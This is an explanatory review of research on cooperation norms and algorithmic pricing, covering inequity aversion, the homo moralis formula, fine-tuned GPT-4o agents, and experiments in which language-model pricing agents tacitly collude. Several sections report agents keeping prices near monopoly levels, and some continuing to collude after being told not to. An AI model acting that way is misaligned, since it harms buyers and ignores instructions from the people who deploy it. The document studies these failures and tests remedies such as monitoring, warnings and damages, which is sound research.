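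Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns them nothing. With guilt built in, two of the five agents kept the river clean and the group collected far more apples. Envy didn't help. In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some nearby apples uneaten. Guilt helped only a little there, but one envious agent was enough to save the apples, because it fined the agents that took more than it did. Each fine reduced the reward of the agent imposing it by 1 and that of the agent receiving it by 50, so the group lost a large part of its gains to fines.

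Much of the benefit came from the timing of the penalty for inequality. An agent that overharvests gains immediately and loses much later, so it has trouble learning that overharvesting caused the loss. The penalty comes right away, and it stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. They also concede that guilty agents are easy to exploit, since cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to share the preference.

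### Judging others by one's own experience

Inequity aversion in this form requires every agent to see the others' rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents estimate those rewards instead. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the prediction to the others. If it has learned that eating an apple earns a reward of 1, it assumes that any agent it sees eating an apple also receives 1. In the version below, the agent also adds a look-ahead, which estimates how much it would earn in future if it were in the other agent's position.

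The table shows average rewards over eight training runs, with five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest, which are versions of the same two games:

| Agents | Clean Up: group total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Commons Harvest: group total | Commons Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity aversion with true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
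| Inequity aversion with own estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

In Clean Up, agents that could not see the true rewards did better than agents that could. Judged only by past rewards, an agent that has been cleaning seems worse off than one that has just eaten, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating altogether, so tuning settled on a weak penalty. The look-ahead to future rewards corrects the misjudgement of cleaners, and it probably explains more of the improvement than hiding the rewards does. However, when agents could see only part of the map, the look-ahead made cooperation collapse, even among agents that were given the true rewards.

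In Commons Harvest, only fines can push the group total below zero. The total averaged −1,935, and although the runs varied too much for this to be a good guide to a typical one, it shows that the preference that preserved the apples in 2018 can also leave agents worse off than having no preference. Even the agents that used their own estimates gained little there, and the poorest of them ended up with almost nothing.

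A group can also earn a high total while dividing the work unfairly. Mohamed and colleagues tested a simpler preference that rewards an agent when the others do well on average. With true rewards, it produced a total of 1,530 in Clean Up, more than any version in the table. But two agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest agent earned nothing.

### When equal rewards are the wrong target

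Inequity aversion treats a difference in rewards as a sign that someone has behaved badly, which is a mistake when the agents' circumstances differ. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If this prisoner betrays the other, who stays silent, the betrayer is sentenced to five years and the victim to three. An inequity-averse victim would feel guilty about the shorter sentence, despite having been betrayed.

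The same error appeared in a version of Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind whatever they did, and the penalties were so large that these agents stopped moving. A related preference, which aims for a set balance between an agent's own rewards and the others', gave low earners a reason to attack high earners, since removing them from the game narrowed the gap.

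Demir and colleagues repair the norm by placing each agent's running total on a scale from its own lowest value so far (0) to its own highest (1). The victim's three years are its worst possible outcome and score 0, while the betrayer's five years are its best and score 1, so the norm now correctly treats the betrayer as better off. Both types of agent harvested and cooperated in tests that combined this scale with two other changes, giving agents with more influence a stronger preference and letting agents share information locally. The tests therefore don't show how much the new scale achieved alone. The designer also had to set the strength of each agent's preference by hand, which requires knowing beforehand how the agents differ.

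### Acting as if everyone did the same

Instead of comparing results, an agent can ask what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The economists Alger and Weibull turned this idea, which goes back to Kant, into a formula they call *homo moralis*. Let $\pi(x,y)$ be an agent's payoff when it chooses $x$ and the other agent chooses $y$. Its utility is

$$U(x,y) = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x)$$

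When $k$ is 0, the agent considers only its own payoff, and when $k$ is 1, it considers only what it would earn if the other agent acted the same way.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what the formula implies. Two players each cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator therefore has a utility of $(1-k)\times 5 + k \times 1$, or $5-4k$. The full set is:

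| Agent's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3$ | $3k$ |
| Defect | $5-4k$ | $1$ |

The agent cooperates with a cooperator if $k$ is above 0.5, and with a defector if $k$ is above one third. Above 0.5, it therefore cooperates whatever the other player does, so a player that always defects would earn 5 in every round and leave the agent with 0. Between one third and 0.5, the agent cooperates with defectors but defects against cooperators, because cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 against a defector and by 2 against a cooperator.

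Inequity aversion has a different weakness in this game, which is that two inequity-averse agents can get stuck defecting because neither gains by cooperating alone. An agent with a guilt weight above 0.4 cooperates with a cooperator, because its guilt at being 5 points ahead would outweigh its gain from defecting. It defects against a defector, since cooperating would earn less and leave it behind, so it can't be exploited in the same way.

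A *homo moralis* agent can avoid exploitation if it applies its moral test to a whole strategy instead of a single action. Suppose the players move in turn and the agent considers the rule "cooperate unless the other has already defected". If everyone followed this rule, nobody would defect and everyone would earn 3, just as if everyone always cooperated. The rule therefore passes the test as well as unconditional cooperation does, and it also lets the agent defend itself against a defector.

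### The same norm between two sellers

Now consider the two sellers without costs whose demand is $q = 12 - 2p + 0.8r$, where $p$ is a seller's own price and $r$ its rival's. The derivation that follows is original and does not come from the literature on *homo moralis* discussed here. A seller earns $p\,(12-2p+0.8r)$, and it would earn $p\,(12-1.2p)$ if its rival charged the same price. It therefore maximises

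$$U = (1-k)\,p\,(12-2p+0.8r) + k\,p\,(12-1.2p)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$(1-k)(12-4p+0.8r) + k\,(12-2.4p) = 0$$

If both sellers follow the norm, they charge the same price, so $r = p$ and

$$p = \frac{12}{3.2-0.8k}$$

Sellers whose demand model leaves out the rival reach this same price, although in their case $k$ measured how closely their past prices had moved together. Those sellers misjudged demand, whereas moral sellers understand it perfectly but set prices as if the rival would match them. In both cases, the price rises with $k$ from the Nash price of 3.75 to the monopoly price of 5.

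A moral seller also earns less than a selfish rival. If one seller has a $k$ of 0.5 and the other a $k$ of 0, their prices settle at about 4.23 and 3.85, so buyers pay both sellers more than the Nash price. The moral seller earns 28.0, slightly less than the 28.1 it would earn at that price, and the selfish seller earns 29.6.

The norm fails buyers because "everyone" includes only the sellers. Suppose the moral term instead counts the gains of buyers as well, where a buyer's gain is the difference between what it would have been willing to pay and what it paid. If both sellers charge $p$, the combined gains per seller are $60-0.6p^2$. The same steps then give

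$$p = \frac{12\,(1-k)}{3.2-2k}$$

With $k$ at 0.5, the price is now 2.73, well below the Nash price. The agents, their degree of morality and their knowledge of demand are the same as before, and only the set of people whose interests count has changed.

Fairness between sellers can harm buyers in the same way. At the monopoly price, a seller that cut its price to 4 would raise its profit from 30 to 32, while its rival's would fall to 26. With a guilt weight of 0.5, the gap of 6 subtracts 3 from the value of the cut, leaving 29, so the seller stays at the monopoly price. Envy can help buyers instead. If both sellers charge 3.40, one could raise its profit from 26.9 to 27.1 by charging 3.68, but it would then earn 0.6 less than its rival. With an envy weight of 1, that gap outweighs the gain of 0.2, so the seller keeps its price below the Nash level.

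*Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay* (Han, 2025) simulates two Q-learning sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues. Each seller stores its last 1,000 rounds and relearns from small samples of them. Sellers averse to being outperformed mostly sample rounds with prices at which the rival has rarely earned more than they did. Tolerant sellers do the reverse. Most pairs of averse sellers earned less than the Nash profit, while tolerant pairs captured about 83 percent of the extra profit available to a cartel. With three equally tolerant sellers, that share fell to about 5 percent. Han adds, without giving figures, that inequity aversion of the kind Hughes and colleagues used leads to prices above the competitive level. The outcome depends on the type of learner too, since sellers with no preference about relative performance also ended up near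 the Nash price when neural networks replaced the Q-learning tables.

### A language model trained on the moral formula

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained the *homo moralis* formula into GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. They found that GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time when it moved first in a Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 30 percent for people, and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs.

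They then fine-tuned two new versions, training each further on 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs and worked solutions. The solutions maximised the player's own payoff for the rational version and the *homo moralis* utility, with $k$ at 0.5, for the moral version. The players in these games moved in turn. The moral version learned to cooperate 98 percent of the time when moving first and 89 percent in reply to cooperation, but only 6 percent in reply to defection. This is close to cooperating unless the other player has defected, so the agent was harder to exploit than the simultaneous game suggests.

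Next, two copies of each version set prices in the market of Calvano and colleagues, where the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price 1.925. Each pair played three runs of 300 rounds with a prompt that stressed long-run profit, and three with a prompt that encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting increases sales. Lu and colleagues call these the collusive and competitive prompts. They also paired a moral agent with a rational one. The average prices over the last 20 rounds were:

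| Agent | Rival | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Rational | Rational | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral | Moral | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Moral | Rational | 1.683 | 1.490 |
| Rational | Moral | 1.656 | 1.483 |

The moral pairs set the lowest prices under both prompts and went below the Nash price under the competitive one. This benefits buyers, but the formula predicts higher prices than rational sellers would set. With $k$ at 0.5, it gives a price of about 1.71 in a single round of this market, against 1.473 for rational sellers. Lu and colleagues regard the low prices as consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. That would make sense if "everyone" included buyers, but the utility function behind the training examples counts only the players' own payoffs.

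Part of the mismatch comes from the rational agents. The formula predicts what they charge in a single round, but in a repeated market, patient sellers can have selfish reasons to keep prices high. This could explain why the rational agents charged 1.726 under the collusive prompt, but not why the moral agents charged less than the Nash price under the competitive prompt.

Fine-tuning may also have taught the model something other than the formula. When Lu and colleagues estimated the moral version's preferences from its choices in three kinds of games, they found a $k$ of 0.41, close to the intended 0.5. But they also found a guilt weight of 0.44, although the training examples contained no guilt. Guilt towards the other seller should raise prices, which makes the result harder to explain. Perhaps the examples strengthened GPT-4o's existing general idea of fair dealing, which in a market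 extended to customers. Researchers could test this by checking how often the moral agents mentioned buyers in the explanations they wrote for each price.

Chance may also have contributed. The moral agents rarely changed their prices once they had settled, and each prompt was run three times, so the average depends heavily on where each pair happened to stop. The 0.037 gap from the Nash price, which the agents undercut, is also small compared with the 0.20 difference in their prices between prompts. The experiment is reasonable evidence that training on a norm can lower prices, but weak evidence that *homo moralis* is the norm responsible.

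### Writing outsiders into the objective

A designer who wants to protect buyers can put them into the objective explicitly instead of hoping that a norm extends to them. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained two small language models to maximise

$$J = u - \lambda_e\,e - \lambda_c\,c - \lambda_x\,x$$

where $u$ is the agent's payoff, $e$ is how much hostile opponents gain at its expense, $c$ is how readily it joins in harmful coordination, and $x$ is the harm to others. The weights $\lambda$ determine how much each penalty matters. To measure these quantities, the training program plays the agent against different sets of opponents. In a repeated auction, for example, it pairs the agent with a partner that bids low, to see whether the agent will help keep the price down.

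The models first learned from examples of expert play, much as Lu and colleagues' agents learned from worked solutions. This training consistently made them easier to exploit. Further training with the penalties corrected the problem, and the retrained models scored better on safety than the original models in four of five kinds of game.

An agent does not necessarily learn from a penalty added to its objective. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those that scored above average. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, and both receive a penalty of 1, they score 2 and 0. Each is as far from the average as before, so the penalty has no effect. Arumugam and colleagues therefore measured the agent's exploitability separately for each attempt.

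This method also requires more knowledge from the designer than a general norm does. The designer must decide for each game what counts as harmful coordination, who the outsiders are and how heavily to weigh their losses. If the designer leaves out a group, the agent has no incentive to avoid harming it.

### Do trained-in principles carry over?

A norm is most useful if it guides agents in situations its designer didn't anticipate. The pricing experiment is a small test of this because its agents had trained on Prisoner's Dilemmas. Their behaviour changed in a market, but not in the way the formula implies.

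Lu and colleagues also tried the agents on a bargaining game. One player proposes to split 100 points equally or unequally, and if the other refuses, each gets only 10. They say a *homo moralis* agent should propose the unequal split and accept any offer, because an agent equally likely to play either role would still average 50 points if everyone did this, while a refusal would waste most of the points. The moral version always proposed equal shares and accepted an offer of 15 points only 2 percent of the time. The rational version never accepted it, although a player that cares only about its own payoff should prefer 15 points to 10. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o accepted the same offer 54 percent of the time, so fine-tuning made both versions less willing to take an unequal share, which neither formula predicts.

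In another test, each version rated from 0 to 100 how willing it would be to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers when this saves more lives. The rational version's rating was 20 with a family member on board and 87.5 with a coworker. The moral version's ratings were about 66 and 67, which fits a rule that treats everyone alike. But GPT-4o's ratings were already about 66 and 71, so the moral training changed little here.

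Fine-tuning GPT-4o only on examples about Prisoner's Dilemmas also made it much better, on a standard safety test, at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards.

A designer should therefore treat a trained-in norm as a tendency and check it in each new setting. An agent trained on examples of fair pricing might pass a test of similar examples and still collude in a market that looks different. A designer would learn more from testing it on another kind of problem, such as an auction.

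## What language-model agents already know, and what they are told

Language models learn from text that includes economics textbooks, so a pricing agent built on one starts out knowing that customers buy less as prices rise. If sellers charged high prices mainly because they didn't know this, language-model agents should compete hard from the first round. But the agents also start out knowing that rivals retaliate against price cuts and that price wars reduce profits. Experiments with these agents therefore test whether more economic knowledge makes sellers compete more or gives them better reasons to keep prices high.

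### One market, two prompts

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two agents in the market of Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds. Each agent ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When tested as the only seller, GPT-4 had found the monopoly price in all three runs. Before each round, the agent received its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds. The model keeps no memory between rounds, so the agent also received the plans and insights it had written the round before. It didn't receive the demand formula or learn that its competitor was a program.

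Fish and colleagues wrote two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore. The profit prompt also repeated the goal and ruled out actions that would undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt instead allowed the agent to set risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

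In 21 runs with the undercutting prompt, prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.689, which gives a collusion index of 0.48. In 21 runs with the profit prompt, prices were considerably higher, in some runs above the monopoly price of 1.925, and joint profits came close to the monopoly level.

Even without the undercutting prompt, agents knew the fact that Asker and colleagues had built into their sellers, that pricing below a competitor typically sells more. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents with no market history whether this was true, agents under both prompts answered yes in all 20 trials. The wording therefore changed how the agents used their existing knowledge of demand.

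This helps explain why the same fact had such different effects in the two studies. Asker and colleagues' update rule applied the fact to every price in every round, so it always affected their sellers. A language-model agent's choices depend on the fact together with everything else the model has learned, and the prompt affects how much the fact counts.

### Worries about price wars

The agents' written plans suggest that they weighed it against the risk of a price war. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60 percent of those 221 came from agents under the profit prompt. But a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices, and the plans contained more than 88,000 sentences in total.

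Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether such a worry changes prices. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights so they could not contradict the new plan. They had the agent choose its price again. Across 3,024 trials, the new prices were 0.039 higher on average than the originals. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Since they erased the insights in both tests, the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

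Worrying about price wars raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt but by 0.020 under the profit prompt, probably because agents under the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars. Plans to undercut, by contrast, had a larger effect under the profit prompt.

The worry may also be exaggerated. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent reacted to its rival's previous price after the first 100 rounds. Under the profit prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent set its own price only about 0.01 lower in the next round. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one permanently cuts its price to 1.66. By these estimates, the other would eventually lower its price by about 0.05, and the seller that cut first would earn 0.39 per round instead of 0.34. But the estimates mostly reflect small price changes, and the agents might react more strongly to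 a large cut.

### Newer models and auctions

The problem persists in more capable models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, an index of 0.70, and the median run's price was 1.72.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from another company. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but the price levels differed from the earlier results. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the Nash price. A designer therefore can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will lead to similar prices with another.

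Wording mattered in auctions too. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid 300 times in first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments when the agent wins, and the other included a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Any bidder who understands the rules already knows both facts. With the first reminder, each agent earned 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction on average, so the winner paid about 77 percent of that value. With the second, the winner paid nearly the full value.

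After each auction, these agents learned the lowest bid that would have won. Similar feedback had returned Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders to competitive bids, but it didn't do so here under the first reminder. Unlike those Q-learners, a language-model agent can also use a rival's bid to judge whether the rival is willing to keep bids low. The experiment is small, with 12 runs per prompt, but it shows that such feedback may not restore competitive bids among agents that reason about each other.

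### Telling agents how much the future matters

If agents keep prices high to avoid later losses, telling them to put less weight on future profit should lower prices. Fish and colleagues tried this by rewriting the undercutting prompt to describe earlier profit as always preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

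The instruction may have been too vague to have an effect. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, yet the threat of a price war can still deter it from undercutting. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, instead gave each agent its discount factor as a number. They used a smaller model derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and ran each pairing ten times. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.801. Two with a discount factor of 0 settled at 1.472, almost exactly the Nash price, and a mixed pair settled at 1.619.

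These agents had the same knowledge of economics, but their prices depended on the goal they received. As with Asker and colleagues' sellers, knowing about demand led to competitive prices only when the agents ignored future profit.

High prices also depended on the rival. Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language-model agent with a trained Q-learning seller whose policy was fixed. Prices never stabilised in 1,000 rounds, and the lower of the two final prices averaged 1.506. The agent wrote that it was holding its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner's table could represent this only through the last pair of prices. Pairing the model with a version less than half its size instead hardly lowered the price, which averaged 1.775. Despite their different capabilities, both versions responded to a steady high price by staying close to it.

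More sellers made coordination harder, though less than the headline figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues compared every market with the two-seller Nash price of 1.47. By that measure, five sellers were only 3 percent above the competitive level. But the Nash price falls as sellers enter, and the monopoly price rises. Recalculating both from the demand formula gives:

| Number of sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Collusion index |
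|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three agents reached the full monopoly price. The runs with five sellers never stabilised, so the figure for them is the lowest of their final prices, and their average price was higher.

### What the agent sees

A designer also decides what market data an agent receives and how it reports its choice. Bichler and colleagues compared two setups in their market where the cheaper seller gets every customer and most standard learners reach the Nash price. In the first, which resembles that of Fish and colleagues, the agent reads the raw record of past rounds, including its rival's prices, and picks one price each round. In the second, the agent reads a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds that leaves out its rival's prices.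 It then assigns a probability to each of the 21 possible prices, and a program draws the prices for the next rounds from those probabilities.

Buyers kept 15 percent of the gains from trade when two agents used the first setup and 95 percent when two used the second.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the market of Calvano and colleagues and changed the first setup one part at a time, with five runs for each version. They found that what the agent read mattered much more than the form of its answer. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the index, and so did summarising the history, but just shortening the raw history had no such effect. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history together lowered the index further, and the whole second setup, with 50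 rounds between decisions, lowered it to 0.13.

The agents' notes changed in the same way. With raw histories and visible prices, 96 to 99 percent of the notes discussed the rival, both when the agent gave one price and when it gave a set of probabilities. With summaries and hidden prices, only 3 to 6 percent did, and most discussed which of the agent's own prices had been profitable. Both groups had the same textbook knowledge about retaliation, but the second group had little to apply it to without a record of the rival's behaviour.

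Keppo and colleagues found a similar effect when only one of two patient sellers could see the other's past prices. The average price was 1.576, compared with 1.801 when both could. The seller without the data kept its price steady and ignored attempts to raise prices together, so the other started undercutting it.

But hiding prices doesn't always protect buyers. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent from the first setup with one that read summaries, gave probabilities and chose again every round. When the second agent could see its rival's prices, the market price settled near 0.356, just below the ceiling of 0.36. When it couldn't see them, the price still averaged 0.26, twice the highest Nash price. The first agent kept returning to high prices, and the second could tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. These were single runs, so the exact prices mean little, but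 the runs show that an agent can follow a rival to high prices without seeing the rival's prices.

### Telling agents not to collude

A simpler approach is to instruct the agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, without specifying how the agents should avoid collusion. They ran each pairing five times:

| Pair of sellers | Average price without the instruction | Average price with it |
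|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.312 | 1.044 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.046 | 1.033 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.999 | 1.052 |
| Both patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | 2.087 | 1.444 |

The instruction worked extremely well for buyers, but both columns show serious mistakes by the sellers. Without the instruction, two patient agents charged 2.312, far above the monopoly price, and earned about 0.24 each per round, hardly more than the 0.22 they would have earned at the Nash price. With it, they charged barely more than the unit cost of 1 and earned about 0.02 each. Competing didn't require prices that low, since either agent could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price to about 1.33 on its own.

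The short-sighted agents also priced near cost without any instruction, so the model may have been applying the wrong textbook case. Prices fall to cost when the cheapest seller gets every customer, but not under this market's logit demand. If this explanation is right, the low prices came from a mistaken belief about the market that happened to benefit buyers. An instruction that relies on such a mistake might stop working with a model that understands the market better.

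Other evidence suggests that telling agents not to collude may not work at all. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a 2026 position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that pricing agents running on DeepSeek-R1 still tended to collude when told not to. Keppo and colleagues tested the instruction only on GPT-5-mini, so the difference in models could explain the conflicting results.

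The model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a written ban also failed in an experiment that included GPT-5-mini. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied two firms that choose how much to produce of two products. Prices fall as total output rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each making only one product. The experiment used three language models in six pairings, with 90 runs for each set of rules.

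The market replicates an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which firms earn more if they divide the market between them. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. In the Nash equilibrium, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise from about 63 to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

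Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), by how far the firms' specialisation and market shares exceeded equilibrium levels. Without rules, the average grade was 3.1, and half the runs were graded severe. Adding a ban on collusion and market division to the prompt made no reliable difference.

The type of market may partly explain the contrast with Keppo and colleagues' result. A seller that only sets a price can obey a ban on collusion by charging less. A firm that makes one product more cheaply has a legitimate reason to specialise in it, and a general ban doesn't specify how much specialisation is too much. The average over six pairings could also hide a response by GPT-5-mini alone. The wording of an instruction can change prices, as it did for the moral agents that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned, but no study has shown which instructions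 work across models and markets.

### Changing what pays

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested an enforced version of the ban. A program checked each round's public results for signs of market division. A firm that showed these signs received a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension. It could return to good standing by changing its behaviour. The average grade fell to 1.8, and only 5.6 percent of runs were severe.

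The reasoning behind the penalties doesn't require the agents to care about the rules. If $p$ is the chance that the evidence leads to sanctions, $S$ the expected cost of those sanctions and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit from colluding, a self-interested firm has no reason to collude when

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

With the numbers above, the extra profit is about 356 per round. If the chance of sanctions is 25 percent, they must cost the firm at least about 1,420. The formula counts only one round of extra profit, so if the evidence takes several rounds to build up, the sanctions have to outweigh the gains from all of them.

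The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the information that came with them. In every round, the agents received a notice stating their current status, the kinds of behaviour under review and how to recover from a penalty. Such specific notices might have had some effect even without fines.

Garra's experiment comes closer to separating the two, because it tested a warning and actual penalties separately. The warning was two sentences in the prompt, stating that a regulator monitored the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. Agents that ignored it were not penalized.

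In the other version, Garra subtracted expected damages from the profits that the agents saw, without telling them why. The damages depended on each seller's recent overcharges, meaning the amount by which its price exceeded the Nash price times the quantity it sold. A running total $X$ kept 90 percent of its previous value each round and added 15 percent of the new overcharge. The program then multiplied $X$ by a detection probability, which for sellers with a constant index $z$ above 0.2 was

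$$\phi = 0.02 + 0.8\,(z - 0.2)$$

Suppose two sellers stay at the monopoly price, where $z$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0.66. Quantities in this version of the market are 100 times larger, so each seller earns 33.7 per round before damages. The running total settles at 24.7, so damages are 0.66 × 24.7, or 16.3. This leaves each seller with 17.4, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price, so damages make the monopoly price less profitable than the Nash price.

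A third measure added another seller that chose its price at random each round, between about 1.43 and 1.52. Garra ran each measure seven times with each of Fish and colleagues' two prompts:

| Measure | Profit prompt: price | Profit prompt: index | Undercutting prompt: price | Undercutting prompt: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 1.398 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 1.453 | −0.04 |
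| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.08 | 1.432 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 1.290 | −0.57 |

Under the profit prompt, the warning cut the excess over the Nash price by more than half, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price, compared with three with expected damages. Seven runs are too few to be sure that damages work better than a warning, although they also did in the larger experiment on market division. Under the undercutting prompt, prices were already below the Nash price, and neither the warning nor the damages lowered them further.

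The damages worked better than expected from their formula. They made the monopoly price unprofitable, but two sellers charging about 1.65 could still have kept 26.9 each, well above the 22.3 they would earn at the Nash price. The agents ended at 1.508. They may not have found the more profitable price, since they weren't told the formula and their plans showed no sign that they had worked it out. Agents that understood the penalties might settle at the highest price that is still profitable, so telling them the exact rules could make the penalties less effective.

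Adding a seller that set prices at random had the largest effect. A third seller lowers prices through ordinary competition, but the index in the table already accounts for this by using a Nash price of 1.389 for the two language-model sellers, and they ended below even that price. Without the third seller, the agents under the profit prompt tended to follow each other's prices. When one charged 0.10 less, the other charged about 0.017 less in the next round. With the third seller present, that response almost disappeared, perhaps because its random prices made it harder for the other two to coordinate.

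## Would self-interested owners keep the built-in knowledge?

A program with built-in knowledge that demand slopes downward can bring prices down, but its owner installed it to make money. Whether the knowledge raises the owner's profit depends on which program the rival's owner installs, so the choice of program is itself a game.

Suppose two owners can each install an uninformed program, which learns only from its own profits, or an informed one, which also knows something about demand. The profits below are invented. The two markets differ in how quickly an uninformed program reacts to a price cut:

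| Owner's program | Slow reactions: rival uninformed | Slow reactions: rival informed | Quick reactions: rival uninformed | Quick reactions: rival informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Informed | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

When rivals react slowly to price cuts, an informed program earns more than an uninformed one, whether or not its rival is informed. Both owners therefore install the knowledge and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 5 each if neither had. Buyers get low prices without a regulator having to step in. When rivals react quickly, an informed program's price cut soon brings the rival's price down too. An uninformed program then earns more against either kind of rival, so both owners leave the knowledge out and earn 5 each.

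In Asker and colleagues' simulations, whether built-in knowledge benefits its owner depends on when the owner counts its profits. Two short-sighted own-action sellers earn about 3.17 each at their median price. If one owner switches to full counterfactual updates, both sellers end up at the Nash price and earn 0.065 each. While prices are falling, the informed seller can take the whole market. An owner might therefore keep the program if it looked only at the first few weeks, but would remove it if it looked at profits after prices settled.

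### Owners who choose the settings

Owners may not want a slow learner either. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports an argument by den Boer and co-authors that firms may not stick with Q-learning, because they would switch to other programs if that let them exploit a Q-learner during its training.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) simulated a game in which all owners use Q-learning but choose its settings. Each owner picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from ten values each, which gives 1,000 possible programs and a million pairings. The programs set prices from 0 to 6 in a market where sellers have no costs and the seller with the lower price gets every customer. The researchers ran each pairing 40 times for 40,000 rounds and averaged profits over all rounds, including those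 spent learning.

They found a single equilibrium, in which both owners choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22, and prices stay only slightly above the competitive level. The owners count profits from all rounds equally, yet they do best with programs that give little weight to future profits. This is encouraging for built-in knowledge, since knowing demand lowers prices most when programs are short-sighted.

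Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices require designers to coordinate their settings. But in their study, owners could choose only constant exploration rates, and every program started untrained. Calvano and colleagues' sellers explored less over time. A firm could also train its program in a simulator before using it.

### A simple rule against a learner

An owner can also install a fixed rule. Marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay offer sellers free tools that match or undercut the lowest competing price. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested such a rule in the market used by Calvano and colleagues, where sellers chose among ten prices ranging from the Nash price to the monopoly price. One seller always used Q-learning, and the other used either Q-learning or a rule that undercut the first seller's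 last price by one step.

Over 100 runs, the second seller earned 0.320 per round with Q-learning and 0.361 with the rule. Its average price was also higher with the rule, at 1.870 instead of 1.787. Two learners needed about 350,000 rounds to settle, compared with 40,000 for a learner facing the rule.

The rule raises prices because it never changes. When a learner cuts its price, the rule-follower charges just below it in the next round, and when the learner raises its price, the rule-follower's price rises too. This soon teaches the learner to charge the monopoly price whatever the other seller does. Two learners have more trouble predicting each other, and they settle on a middling price.

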